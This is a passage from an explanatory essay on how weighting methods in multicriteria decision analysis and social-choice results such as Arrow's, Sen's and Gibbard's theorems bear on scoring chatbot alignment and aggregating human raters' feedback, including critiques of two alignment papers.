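The systems and the evaluator's values are the same as before, but each old point of safety is now two points, so with an unchanged weight, the same difference in safety counts double. To correct for this, she has to halve the weight of safety relative to privacy, from 1:1 to 1:2, which puts B ahead again. The ranking depends on the scale, just as the choice between the city route and the motorway depended on the unit of travel time. *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* warns users of weighted averages about this dependence.

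An ordinary purchase can go wrong in the same way. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) gives the example of a car buyer who puts 0.7 of the weight on price and 0.1 each on fuel economy, performance and style. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The cheapest, a Cavalier, is no better than the others on anything but price, and the most expensive, an Accord, is best on everything else. If each scale runs from 0 for the worst car to 10 for the best, the Cavalier wins with 7.0 points to the Accord's 3.0. The $200 difference spans the whole price scale, so it gets the full weight that the buyer meant for price in general.

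Tofallis recommends multiplying scores instead of adding them, because the analyst then doesn't need to choose a normalisation. Changing a scale's unit multiplies every option's product by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. But the evaluator who restated the safety scale also moved its zero. B wins by 6,000 to 5,400 if she multiplies the original scores, but A wins by 4,800 to 4,500 if she multiplies the restated ones. Multiplication seems to solve the problem only for scores with a true zero, and judgements of safety and privacy rarely have one.

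### Ways of asking for weights

The simplest method is point allocation, in which a person divides 100 points among the values, so 60 points for safety become a weight of 0.6. The question need not state what levels of safety the options provide, so two people can both give safety 60 points while thinking of quite different changes in safety.

In SMART, the simple multi-attribute rating technique, a person ranks the values, gives the least important one 10 points and gives the others more. Swing weighting starts from an imaginary option that is as bad as possible on every value. The person picks the value they would most like to raise from its worst level to its best, gives that change 100 points, and gives the same change in each other value 100 points or fewer. In both methods, a value's weight is its points divided by the total. The UK government guidance *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision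 Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* treats swing weighting as the critical element of MCDA because it accounts for how far apart the best and worst options are.

The number a weighting method starts from can influence people's answers. *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation* (Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan, 2022) gives the example of a hypothetical person who assigns four criteria 10, 20, 35 and 70 points with SMART, and 50, 70, 80 and 100 with swing weighting. The criteria are in the same order both times, but the most important one gets a weight of 0.52 from SMART and 0.33 from swing weighting.

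The trade-off procedure derives weights from changes that a person judges equally good, rather than from ratings of importance. Suppose rents range from €600 to €1,500 and commutes from 5 to 15 km. A tenant says that cutting the rent from €1,500 to €1,050 would be exactly as good as cutting the commute from 15 km to 5 km. If each euro matters equally to the tenant, half the range of rents is worth the whole range of commutes, so the commute gets half the weight of rent. If these are the only two criteria, rent has a weight of 2/3 and the commute 1/3.

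Some people can rank their values but say no more than that. Rank-order centroid weights use only the ranking. With n values, the one in place i gets

weight = (1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/n) / n

For three ranked values, the weights are 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11, which are the averages over all sets of weights consistent with the ranking. This is convenient, but someone who values safety slightly more than privacy gets the same weights as someone who values it far more.

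In the best-worst method, a person compares the most important value with each of the others, and each of the others with the least important, on a scale from 1 (equal importance) to 9. Suppose a parent answers that safety is 2 times as important as privacy and 6 times as important as convenience, and that privacy is 4 times as important as convenience. These answers are slightly inconsistent, since 2 × 4 is 8, not 6. The linear version of the method finds the weights S, P and C that come closest to fitting all three answers, by making the largest of |S − 2P|, |S − 6C| and |P − 4C| as small as possible. This gives about 0.59 for safety, 0.32 for privacy and 0.09 for convenience.

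*The Analytic Hierarchy Process* (R. W. Saaty, 1987) presents the analytic hierarchy process (AHP) as a general theory of measurement. In AHP, people compare the importance of every pair of values. Their answers fill a matrix in which each entry is the importance of the row's value divided by the importance of the column's value.

| | Safety | Privacy | Convenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1 | 2 | 6 |
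| Privacy | 1/2 | 1 | 4 |
| Convenience | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1 |

Each row has a weighted sum, found by multiplying each entry by the weight of its column and adding the results. If the parent's answers were perfectly consistent, this sum would be exactly 3 times the row's own weight, because there are three values. When the answers are inconsistent, no weights make this true for every row. The AHP uses the principal eigenvector, which is the set of positive weights for which every row's sum is the same multiple, λ, of that row's weight. For this matrix the weights are again about 0.59, 0.32 and 0.09, and λ is 3.009.

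The more inconsistent the answers, the further λ rises above the number of values, n. The consistency index is (λ − n)/(n − 1), here 0.0046. Dividing it by the average index for random matrices of the same size, about 0.58 for three values, gives a consistency ratio of 0.008. The usual advice is to ask the person to reconsider if the ratio is above 0.1. The AHP and the best-worst method require the same comparisons for three values, but for ten values the AHP requires 45 and the best-worst method requires 17.

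A low consistency ratio shows that a person's answers agree with one another, but not that they express what the person cares about. A low ratio may not make the method more helpful either. In *Are multi-criteria decision-making tools useful?*, Ishizaka and Siraj ran experiments with incentives and found that inconsistency in people's judgements had no effect on the usefulness of the tools they tested.

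### Distances and data-driven weights

TOPSIS, the technique for order of preference by similarity to ideal solution, also uses weights but scores options by distance instead of a weighted sum. An analyst rescales the scores on each value, commonly by dividing them by the square root of the sum of their squares, and multiplies them by the weights. The analyst then combines the best results on each value into an imaginary ideal option and the worst results into an imaginary worst option. An option's score is its distance from the worst option divided by the sum of its distances from the worst and the ideal. With equal weights and the original safety scale, System A scores 0.35 and System B scores 0.65. Someone still has to supply the weights, and adding a new system to the comparison can change both imaginary options.

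Entropy weights require no judgement about importance. For each value, the analyst converts the options' scores to shares by dividing each score by their total. The entropy of these shares, divided by its maximum, is 1 when all options score the same and lower when they differ. Each value's weight is proportional to 1 minus this ratio. For Systems A and B, the shares are 0.53 and 0.47 on safety and 0.44 and 0.56 on privacy, so privacy gets a weight of 0.78 and safety 0.22.

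These weights are higher for privacy because the two systems differ more on it, and they would be the same for an evaluator who cared only about safety. If both systems were equally dangerous, safety would get no weight. That wouldn't affect a choice between the two, since their safety scores would be the same. But a regulator deciding whether to permit either one would get a total that left out the danger. Swing weighting also gives less weight to a value when the options hardly differ on it, but there a person judges how much the difference matters.

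### How stable people's weights are

If the scales run from the worst option available to the best, a person should change the weights whenever the range changes. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the ranges and found that people adjusted too little. On an index where 0 is no adjustment and 1 is full adjustment, Monat reports that their results ran from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, found in two experiments that the amount of adjustment depends on how people are asked for their weights. According to Monat, the index was 0.12 when people rated importance directly, 0.62 with swing weighting and 0.63 to 0.78 with trade-offs.

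Even an adjustment of 0.62 can be too small. In the car example, price would still have a weight of about 0.51, and the Cavalier would win by 5.1 points to 4.9. Full adjustment would cut the weight to 0.18 and give the Accord 8.2 points to the Cavalier's 1.8. Monat concludes that analysts should stop expecting people to adjust. He proposes letting people state how important price is in general, and scoring prices on a global scale between the best and worst they can imagine paying. This assumes that people have such a range in mind when they state a weight. Von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on people's intuitive ranges were no better than weights for ranges set by the experimenters, which counts against the proposal.

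Dividing a value into parts also changes its weight. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, studied how people's weights change when objectives appear in more detail. Marttunen and colleagues report that this experiment and every later one on the question found that splitting an objective changed its weight. Typically, the parts get more weight in total than the undivided objective. Suppose a company splits safety into protection from self-harm, from violence and from fraud, and lists these three aims alongside privacy. Someone who weighted all four aims equally would give safety a total weight of 0.75, perhaps without meaning to.

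Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, explain the effect by supposing that people start with equal weights and adjust them too little, and they use this model to estimate and correct the bias. Warnings alone may not prevent the bias. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, instructed and trained local residents and students who were weighing objectives for regulating a lake and river system. Marttunen and colleagues cite this study as one in which the bias appeared even though participants had been told to avoid it.

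Weighting the main headings first and then dividing each heading's weight among its items can instead give too much weight to items in short lists. If a heading has only one item, that item gets the heading's entire weight, whereas five items would have to split it. People also tend to avoid giving main headings very high or low weights, which contributes to the problem. Marttunen and colleagues examined 61 real environmental and energy cases and found signs of this effect.

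However, they found no evidence in those cases that people simply tend towards equal weights. Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2021), in *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making*, studied 146 students choosing a means of transport and found that this tendency was weaker with the AHP and the best-worst method than with SMART, swing weighting and point allocation. People may have firmer priorities when they face a real decision, so laboratory results could overstate the problem.

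The choice of method seems to matter for real preferences too. In an experiment by Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 407 people, mostly students, each named three jobs relevant to their own situation, picked two to five criteria, and weighted these by five methods in random order. The top-ranked job depended on the method for 31% of participants, and the complete ranking did for 44%.

The weights varied more. With the AHP's usual scale, participants on average weighted their most important criterion nearly four times as heavily as the next, but the same people gave ratios below 1.5 with swing weighting and direct rating. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen attribute much of the disagreement to the limited set of numbers people use. In swing weighting, for example, 62% used only multiples of ten.

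The AHP's verbal labels add to the difficulty. On its usual scale, "strongly more important" stands for a ratio of 5. Some participants used a scale on which the same words stood for 2.33, and they chose each label about as often as participants using the usual scale did. With two values, someone who said "strongly" would get weights of 0.83 and 0.17 on the usual scale, and 0.70 and 0.30 on the other. Part of the difference between two people's alignment scores could therefore come from how the labels are converted into numbers.

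More recent work supports the conclusion that weights depend on how people are asked for them. Rezaei and colleagues asked 146 students in Tehran to weigh the cost, travel time, environmental effects and comfort of four means of transport. SMART and swing weighting gave the same most and least important criteria for only 108 of them. Among these students, the most important criterion had an average weight of 0.42 under SMART and 0.36 under swing weighting, and the least important had 0.07 and 0.13, respectively. The researchers attribute this to anchoring, a tendency to stay too close to an initial number, which is 10 in SMART and 100 in swing weighting.

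The best-worst method spread the weights further, with an average of 0.56 for the most important criterion. Rezaei, who devised the method, and his colleagues infer that it is less biased because it has two opposite starting points. An earlier experiment by Rezaei gives this some support. Participants estimated quantities whose true sizes he knew, and with both SMART and swing weighting they overestimated the small ones and underestimated the large ones. But nobody knows the students' true weights for transport, so the wider spread could be an improvement or an overcorrection.

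Even the trade-off procedure, which did best at adjusting to ranges, gives different weights depending on which criterion the others are compared with. Sun and colleagues gave 336 people a choice of apartments that differed in rent, commute and distance to shops. The average weights were 0.59, 0.27 and 0.14 when the questions compared the other criteria with the person's most important one, and 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12 when they used the least important one. These averages are fairly close, but the middle criterion's weight changed by as much as 0.66 for one person. Combining both sets of questions gave weights of 0.58, 0.30 and 0.12. Sun and colleagues consider the combined weights less biased, but combining two distorted sets of answers doesn't necessarily produce the right weights.

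### When a copy changes the ranking

People using the AHP can also compare options in pairs on each value and convert their answers into scores that add up to 1 for that value. *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies* (Belton and Gear, 1983) showed that, with these scores, adding a copy of the leading option can put a different option first, a change called a rank reversal.

Adding a system can reverse the ranking of two others, even with only two equally weighted values. Suppose System Y is 4 times as good as System X on privacy, and X is 3 times as good as Y on safety. If the scores for each value are scaled to sum to 1, Y leads by 0.525 to 0.475. If another company then releases an exact copy of Y and the scores are rescaled to include it, X takes the lead.

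| | Privacy | Safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, before the copy | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.475 |
| Y, before the copy | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.525 |
| X, after the copy | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.356 |
| Y, after the copy | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.322 |
| Copy of Y | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.322 |

This is a version of the problem with the safety scale. The scores on each value must add up to 1, so adding the copy shrinks all the existing scores. They shrink more on privacy, where Y holds most of the total, so the same weight on privacy counts for less. If the evaluator compensated by raising the weight on privacy to 0.59 and lowering the weight on safety to 0.41, Y would lead X again.

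Thomas Saaty, who devised the AHP, replied that some reversals are legitimate. In *Rank from Comparisons and from Ratings in the Analytic Hierarchy/Network Processes*, he accepts that adding a new option should not change the ranking of independent options, unless the new option introduces or removes criteria and changes people's judgements. He distinguishes rating each option separately against a standard, which preserves the ranking, from comparing options with one another, which may change it. Defenders of the AHP argue that comparisons sometimes should change the ranking, for instance when an option loses some of its appeal because it is no longer scarce. *Some Comments on Saaty's AHP* takes the middle position that rank reversal does not invalidate the method but makes it necessary to identify where the method is suitable.

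There seems to be little reason to consider a chatbot less well aligned because another company has copied it, though scarcity may matter to someone buying a painting. An evaluator who did care about scarcity could score it as a separate value. If being copied lowers a chatbot's score, the maker of X could take first place by persuading someone to copy Y. Ratings against a fixed standard therefore seem better for measuring alignment.

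Another variant of the AHP divides the scores on each value by the highest one instead of by their sum. X then gets 0.25 for privacy and 1 for safety, a total of 0.625. Y gets 1 and 0.33, a total of 0.667. Adding copies of a system doesn't change the result. But a new system with four times Y's privacy would still cut X's privacy score to 0.06 and Y's to 0.25. X would then lead Y by 0.53 to 0.29 unless the evaluator revised the weights.

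### Setting weights for a group

Groups often average their members' weights. If everyone accepts the same scores, this gives the same total as averaging the members' own totals. But the mean can hide a disagreement, as it did with Ana's and Ben's scores. *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1998) points out that averages over large groups tend towards equal weights and do not describe individual behaviour.

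Averaging people's weights can also overrule a majority. With the original scores, System A beats System B only if safety has a weight above 0.6. Suppose three people give it 0.55, 0.55 and 0.9. Two of them prefer B, but the mean weight is 0.67, which favours A. Averaging may also give people a reason to exaggerate. If their honest weights were 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7, the mean would favour B, but the third person could secure A by claiming a weight of 1.

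Groups that use the AHP usually take the geometric mean of their members' answers, because the arithmetic mean can give contradictory results. Suppose one person says that safety is 4 times as important as privacy and another says that it is a quarter as important. The arithmetic mean makes safety 2.125 times as important as privacy. If the question had been how important privacy is relative to safety, the arithmetic mean would have made privacy 2.125 times as important as safety. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases.

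Negotiation lets people explain why they chose their weights, and they may discover that they were thinking of different ranges. Some analysts have experts judge the technical details and ask stakeholders to weigh only the main objectives. For an alert system, engineers might estimate how many conversations the software flags by mistake, while parents and teenagers decide how much privacy matters. Marttunen and colleagues warn that people who never see the details may find it harder to understand what a broad objective includes.

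A group may not need to agree on exact weights. Sensitivity analysis varies the weights to see when the ranking changes. *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)*, from the Government Analysis Function, includes it as a step after which analysts may return to the weighting stage. If every member gives safety a weight below 0.6, they all prefer B and don't need to settle whether the right weight is 0.3 or 0.5. The threshold has to be reported with its scale, because on the restated safety scale it is 0.43. Some methods allow for disagreement about weights by accepting a set of admissible weights or by comparing options in pairs without computing a total.

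If some members' weights are above 0.6 and others' are below it, sensitivity analysis shows where they disagree but can't settle the disagreement. The members could instead vote directly on the systems, which is straightforward with two systems but much less so with three.

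## Impossibility theorems for combining rankings

Suppose a company is choosing between three norms for its chatbot when a teenager tells it about suicidal thoughts: alert nobody, alert the parents, or alert a trained counsellor. Of three stakeholders, Ana prefers no alert, then the parents, then the counsellor, who would be a stranger. Ben prefers the parents, then the counsellor, then no alert. Cleo prefers the counsellor, then no alert, then the parents, because they may be part of the problem.

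| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | No alerts | Parents | Counsellor |
| Ben | Parents | Counsellor | No alerts |
| Cleo | Counsellor | No alerts | Parents |

If they vote on two norms at a time, Ana and Cleo choose no alerts over alerting parents, Ana and Ben choose alerting parents over alerting the counsellor, and Ben and Cleo choose alerting the counsellor over no alerts. This is a majority cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Each norm loses to another by two votes to one, so the order of voting decides the outcome. If the group first votes between no alerts and alerting parents, and then between the winner and alerting the counsellor, it ends up alerting the counsellor. If it first votes between alerting parents and alerting the counsellor, and then between the winner and no alerts, it ends up with no alerts.

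No alignment score can reproduce these majorities. Whichever norm gets the highest number, two of the three people prefer a different one.

Cycles may be uncommon in practice. With three people and three options, only 12 of the 216 combinations of strict rankings (about 6%) produce one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that this share grows with the number of people and options if all combinations are equally likely, but that even small systematic departures from this assumption can make cycles much rarer. Still, a company that adopts majority voting in advance can't be sure of avoiding them, and Arrow proved that any rule that always produces a consistent ranking of three or more options must violate some other reasonable condition.

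### Arrow's conditions

A profile is a list R₁, …, Rₙ of the rankings of n stakeholders, with ties allowed. Arrow asked for a rule F that turns profiles into group rankings. In the table, x ≻ᵢ y means stakeholder i ranks x above y, x ≻ y means the group ranks x above y, and x ≿ y means the group ranks x at least as high as y. The conditions come from *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

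| Condition | In words | Formally |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works whatever rankings people have. | F(R₁, …, Rₙ) exists for every profile. |
| Ordering | The group ranking has no gaps and no cycles. | For all x, y and z, x ≿ y or y ≿ x; and if x ≿ y and y ≿ z, then x ≿ z. |
| Unanimity | If everyone ranks x above y, so does the group. | If x ≻ᵢ y for every i, then x ≻ y. |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's order of two options depends only on how people order those two. | If Rᵢ and Rᵢ* agree on x and y for every i, then F(R₁, …, Rₙ) and F(R₁*, …, Rₙ*) agree on x and y. |
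| Non-dictatorship | Nobody gets their way in every case. | There is no i such that, for every profile and all x and y, x ≻ᵢ y implies x ≻ y. |

By Arrow's theorem, no rule meets all five conditions when there are at least three options and a finite number of stakeholders greater than one. Pairwise majority voting meets every condition except ordering. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, show that any rule meeting the other four conditions produces, for some profile, a cycle through all the options. This is worse than a cycle among three of twenty norms, where one of the other seventeen might still beat all the rest.

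Arrow's independence condition requires that a group's ranking of two norms not change merely because people have changed their minds about a third. The condition applies to a fixed set of options. It is easy to confuse with the rank reversals of the analytic hierarchy process, where adding a copy of one system changed the order of two others.

### Why the conditions conflict

*Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 2005) shows that any rule meeting the other four conditions has a dictator. We can work through its first proof using Ana, Ben and Cleo.

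If everyone ranks the counsellor either first or last, the group must also rank it first or last. Otherwise, the group would rank, say, parents at least as high as the counsellor and the counsellor at least as high as no alerts. Now suppose everyone ranks no alerts above parents and keeps the counsellor where it was, which unrestricted domain allows. Nobody has changed how the counsellor compares with either of the other norms, so by independence the group still ranks both pairs as before. By ordering, it must then rank parents at least as high as no alerts. But everyone now prefers no alerts to parents, so unanimity requires the group to rank no alerts above parents.

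Next, suppose everyone ranks the counsellor last. By unanimity, the group does too. Ana, Ben and Cleo then move it to first place in their own rankings, one after another. Once all three have done so, the group must rank it first, again by unanimity. Since the group can never rank it in the middle, one person's move must take it from last to first in the group ranking. Suppose this person is Ben.

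Now suppose that Ana ranks the counsellor first, Cleo ranks it last, and Ben ranks parents first, the counsellor second and no alerts third. Ana and Cleo can order the other two norms as they like. Each person ranks parents and the counsellor in the same order as just before Ben's move, when the group ranked the counsellor last, so by independence the group ranks parents above the counsellor. Each person ranks the counsellor and no alerts in the same order as just after his move, when the group ranked the counsellor first, so by independence the group ranks the counsellor above no alerts. By ordering, the group then ranks parents above no alerts. This matches Ben's preference, however Ana and Cleo rank those two norms, and by independence the same holds in every profile. If Ben prefers no alerts to parents, the same argument works with the two norms exchanged.

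Repeating the argument with "no alerts" as the norm that moves shows that one person decides the group's order of "parents" and "counsellor". That person must be Ben, because his move alone changed the group's order of those two. Repeating it with "parents" as the norm that moves shows that Ben also decides between "counsellor" and "no alerts". He therefore decides every pair, which makes him a dictator.

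The argument goes through the stakeholders one at a time, so it works only for a finite number of them. Bonifacio (2026), in *Dictatorial profiles*, gives a new proof that also requires a finite number, and notes that with infinitely many people there need not be an individual dictator.

A dictator in Arrow's sense may have no power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a committee of three in which one member always copies whoever sits nearest. He is always in the majority, so he counts as a dictator even though he only follows. This can happen only when the possible profiles are limited, because under unrestricted domain a dictator prevails even when everyone else disagrees.

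### Values in place of people

The proof uses only the stakeholders' rankings, so it also applies when each ranking comes from a value instead of a stakeholder. Arrow and Hervé Raynaud applied the framework this way in 1986 to industrial decisions with several criteria. One person could hold all three rankings of the alert norms by judging the norms on different values. For privacy, no alerts is best and telling the counsellor, a stranger, is worst. For safety, telling the parents is best because they can act soonest, and no alerts is worst. For a teenager's independence from parents, telling the counsellor is best and telling the parents is worst. Someone who compared two norms at a time and preferred the one that did better on more values would have the same cyclical preferences. Kenneth May suggested in 1954 that this is why people's preferences are often cyclical when researchers ask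 about one pair of options at a time.

Non-dictatorship is less obviously right for values than for people. If OpenAI always put safety ahead of teenagers' privacy and freedom, safety would be a dictator, and some parents might want that. Probably few would want it if the gain in safety were tiny and the loss of privacy were large, but rankings do not record the size of gains and losses.

Susan Hurley objected to unrestricted domain. She argued that a moral value can rank the norms in only one way, whereas a person might have ranked them differently, so a rule for weighing values need not handle every profile. Her argument seems right for one person with settled interpretations of the values, but it is less convincing for a company that chooses its rule before consulting Ana and Ben, who disagree about which norms serve privacy and safety.

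Some related theorems need only a single profile. They replace independence with neutrality, which requires the overall ranking to treat two pairs alike if the same values favour x over y as favour z over w. Michael Morreau has shown that these theorems might sometimes apply to choices between scientific theories, where the criteria include simplicity and fit with the data. Neutrality is a demanding condition for norms, because an evaluator who accepted a slight loss of privacy for a large gain in safety would also have to accept a large loss of privacy for a slight gain in safety.

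### Rights against unanimity

Arrow's conditions give nobody a special say over their own affairs. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) examines rules that do. In its example, two men, Prude and Lewd, have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than leave it to Lewd. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have it go unread.

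If each man decides what he himself reads, Prude's choice puts nobody reading above Prude reading, and Lewd's choice puts Lewd reading above nobody reading. But both men prefer Prude reading to Lewd reading. Each of the three outcomes is therefore worse than another, either by one man's choice or by both men's preference. The conflict arises whenever the group has to choose a best outcome, even without independence or a complete group ranking.

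Alerts can produce the same conflict. Suppose Ana thinks alerts harm teenagers and would harm Ben's child most, while Ben thinks they help teenagers and would help Ana's child most. If each parent controls the setting for their own child, only Ben's child has alerts. Yet both parents would rather that only Ana's child had them. Following this unanimous preference would mean overruling each parent about their own child.

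Ana and Ben agree for incompatible reasons, since alerts can't both harm and help the same teenagers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this spurious unanimity, and gives the example of two men who both want to duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. It seems reasonable to give up unanimity in such cases and keep the rights. The case of Prude and Lewd is harder because they don't disagree about any facts.

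### Gaining by misreporting

So far, we have assumed that everyone reports their ranking honestly. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that no voting rule can guarantee this if it always picks one winner without using chance, at least three options can win, and there is no dictator. Under any such rule, there is some profile of rankings for which someone gets a result they prefer by misreporting their own. Mark Satterthwaite published a closely related proof in 1975.

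Under the Borda count, a person can get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking. With four options, each person's first choice gets 4 points, the second 3, the third 2 and the last 1. Suppose the company adds a fourth norm, alerting the police. Ana ranks no alerts first, then alerting parents, the counsellor and the police. Two others have the same ranking except that they put alerting parents above no alerts. Alerting parents wins by 11 points to 10. If Ana instead claims to rank alerting parents last, it drops to 9 points and no alerts wins with 10. The winner has changed although nobody has changed their order of these two options, so the Borda count also violates independence.

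Averaging scores gives people a reason to exaggerate, just as averaging weights does, but using the median can remove it. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which three people rate a chatbot's answer from 0 to 10, and their honest ratings are 3, 6 and 6. The first person can lower the mean from 5 to 4 by reporting 0 instead of 3, but the median stays at 6.

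If the group rating is the median of individual ratings, nobody can gain by misreporting as long as all they want is a group rating as close as possible to their own. This is compatible with Gibbard's theorem because the assumption about what people want rules out most preferences. A stakeholder who cared only about one chatbot scoring higher than another could still gain by misreporting.

Secrecy gives some protection, since voters who don't know the rule or how others will vote have a harder time manipulating the result. Conitzer and colleagues doubt that developers can rely on secrecy here, any more than they can for computer security. Borda is said to have responded to the complaint that voters could manipulate his method by saying it was meant for honest people.

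### Ways out of Arrow's theorem

A rule can satisfy Arrow's other conditions if it doesn't have to handle every profile. In 1948, Duncan Black studied single-peaked preferences, where the options can be placed along a line so that each person likes them less the further they are from their favourite in either direction. With an odd number of voters, majority voting then never produces a cycle, and the middle voter's favourite beats every other option. Preferences about how sure the software must be before it sends an alert are probably single-peaked. Some people will favour a low threshold and others a high one, but few will prefer both extremes to the middle.

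Ana, Ben and Cleo cannot line up the norms for who should receive the alert in this way, because whichever norm they put in the middle, one of them ranks it last. Discussion might help by getting people to see a choice in terms of the same line, even if they still disagree about the best point on it. Experiments that recorded people's rankings before and after group deliberation are consistent with this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

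The group could instead rank only the pairs of norms on which everyone agrees. This order has no cycles, but it may have large gaps. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, who disagree about every pair, it would be empty. A milder proposal keeps a complete ranking but requires transitivity only for strict preferences, so x can tie with y and y with z even though x is above z. Gibbard proved in 1969 that if the other conditions hold, this leads to an oligarchy, a set of people who get their way whenever they all agree and who can each prevent the group from ranking an option above one they prefer to it.

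Conitzer and colleagues draw the general lesson that independence must be dropped for rules that use only rankings. There are good reasons to drop it besides Arrow's theorem. Marc Fleurbaey gives the example of Ann, who has ten apples and two oranges, and Bob, who has three apples and eleven oranges. Whether either envies the other depends on how they would rank the division with their baskets exchanged. A rule that obeys independence must ignore that information when it compares the present division with any other, so it can't take envy into account.

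Once independence goes, many rules become available, and they can disagree. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | X | Y | Z |
| 4 | X | Z | Y |
| 9 | Y | Z | X |
| 4 | Z | X | Y |
| 2 | Z | Y | X |

With 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, the Borda count gives X 20, Y 24 and Z 25, so Z wins. Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first places, which is Z, and X then beats Y by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs uses the majority preference between each pair of options. These majorities form a cycle, so the rule drops the narrowest, X's 12 to 11 win over Y, and Y comes first. All three rules treat the voters equally, but each picks a different winner.

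The remaining way to avoid the impossibility theorems is to collect more than rankings. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki propose asking people to grade each option in a common language. The grades below are consistent with the rankings that produced the cycle.

| | No alerts | Parents | Counsellor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Excellent | Good | Poor |
| Ben | Terrible | Excellent | Good |
| Cleo | Poor | Terrible | Acceptable |
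| Median | Poor | Good | Acceptable |

The median grades put parents first, then the counsellor, then no alerts. With an odd number of people, at least three, median grading meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. In particular, how the group ranks two norms depends only on the grades for those two. Arrow accepted in a 2012 interview that his theorem does not cover this kind of voting. One drawback is that median grading ranks parents above no alerts, although Ana and Cleo both prefer no alerts.

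It also relies on everyone meaning the same thing by each grade. If Ana grades generously, so that her "good" is Ben and Cleo's "poor" and her "poor" is their "terrible", the counsellor should have come first. Morreau showed that if people's standards can differ widely, grades contain no more information than rankings, and a result close to Arrow's theorem applies. Sen proved that cardinal utilities also fail to avoid the impossibility unless they are comparable between people. A group would need the same comparability to choose meaningful weights for the sum of utilities in Harsanyi's theorem.

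### Arrow and Sen applied to AI training

Developers train chatbots partly by having human raters compare answers, then adjusting the model to give answers more like the ones the raters preferred. In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) treats the raters as voters and the answers as options. Mishra infers from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule can align AI systems democratically, and from Sen's theorem that any system trained in this way will be "misaligned with every user in some dimension".

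Arrow's theorem supports only part of the first claim. A developer can still give every rater an equal say, as the Borda count, instant runoff and ranked pairs all do, but the theorem implies that any such rule fails one of the other conditions. The example with 23 voters already shows, without the theorem, that equal treatment does not settle which rule to use.

In Mishra's example, 30% of raters rank three answers 1, 2, 3, another 45% rank them 2, 3, 1, and the remaining 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. The paper uses it to show that two voting rules can choose different answers. The rankings also form a majority cycle, since 55% prefer answer 1 to answer 2, 75% prefer 2 to 3, and 70% prefer 3 to 1. Majority voting therefore has no winner, which would have illustrated Arrow's theorem better than the point Mishra draws from the example.

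Mishra's example for Sen's theorem doesn't work. In it, two raters rank the answers that a political party is fascist, that it is not fascist, and that the matter is complicated. From best to worst, one rater ranks them complicated, fascist, not fascist, and the other ranks them not fascist, complicated, fascist. Mishra lets the second rater decide between fascist and complicated, and between not fascist and complicated, and then finds an inconsistency. But the second rater's own ranking respects both of those decisions and the only preference the raters share, which is for complicated over fascist.

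Sen's theorem itself still applies to human feedback, but it shows only that rights and unanimity conflict for some preference profiles, not that every system will serve all its users badly. A developer can let users choose their own settings and give up unanimity when people care about each other's settings. Even so, Mishra sensibly recommends that developers publish the rule they use to combine raters' judgements and build systems for particular groups of users instead of one for everybody.

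### Is universal moral alignment impossible?

In *Mission Impossible*, Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue that no single policy can satisfy groups whose moral judgements conflict. In their model, each group finds each action either acceptable or unacceptable in a given context. A policy assigns each action a probability, and it is universally aligned if every action it might take is acceptable to every group.

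Their first proposition is that universal alignment is impossible if the groups disagree and the system can't refuse to act. As written, the assumption about disagreement is too weak to support this, because it requires only one action that one group accepts and another rejects. Suppose one group accepts alerts to parents, another rejects them, and both accept the chatbot giving the teenager a helpline number. Always giving the number would satisfy both groups without refusing to act.

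The conclusion does follow if, in some context, no action is acceptable to all the groups, but that assumption nearly restates the conclusion. How often groups have no acceptable action in common is an empirical question, and agreement between pairs of groups doesn't settle it. If one group accepts only actions a and b, another only b and c, and a third only a and c, each pair shares an acceptable action, but no action is acceptable to all three.

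The second proposition concerns N groups and N actions, where each group accepts only its own action. Habib and colleagues claim that a policy that maximises total welfare takes each action with probability 1/N, and so is aligned with no group. They attribute this to the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, but that theorem is about misreporting preferences under rules without chance, and it doesn't imply a uniform policy. Maximising welfare doesn't require one either. Each action satisfies exactly one group, so total welfare is the same however the probability is divided among the actions. Always taking the first group's action therefore also maximises total welfare, and it is perfectly aligned with that group.

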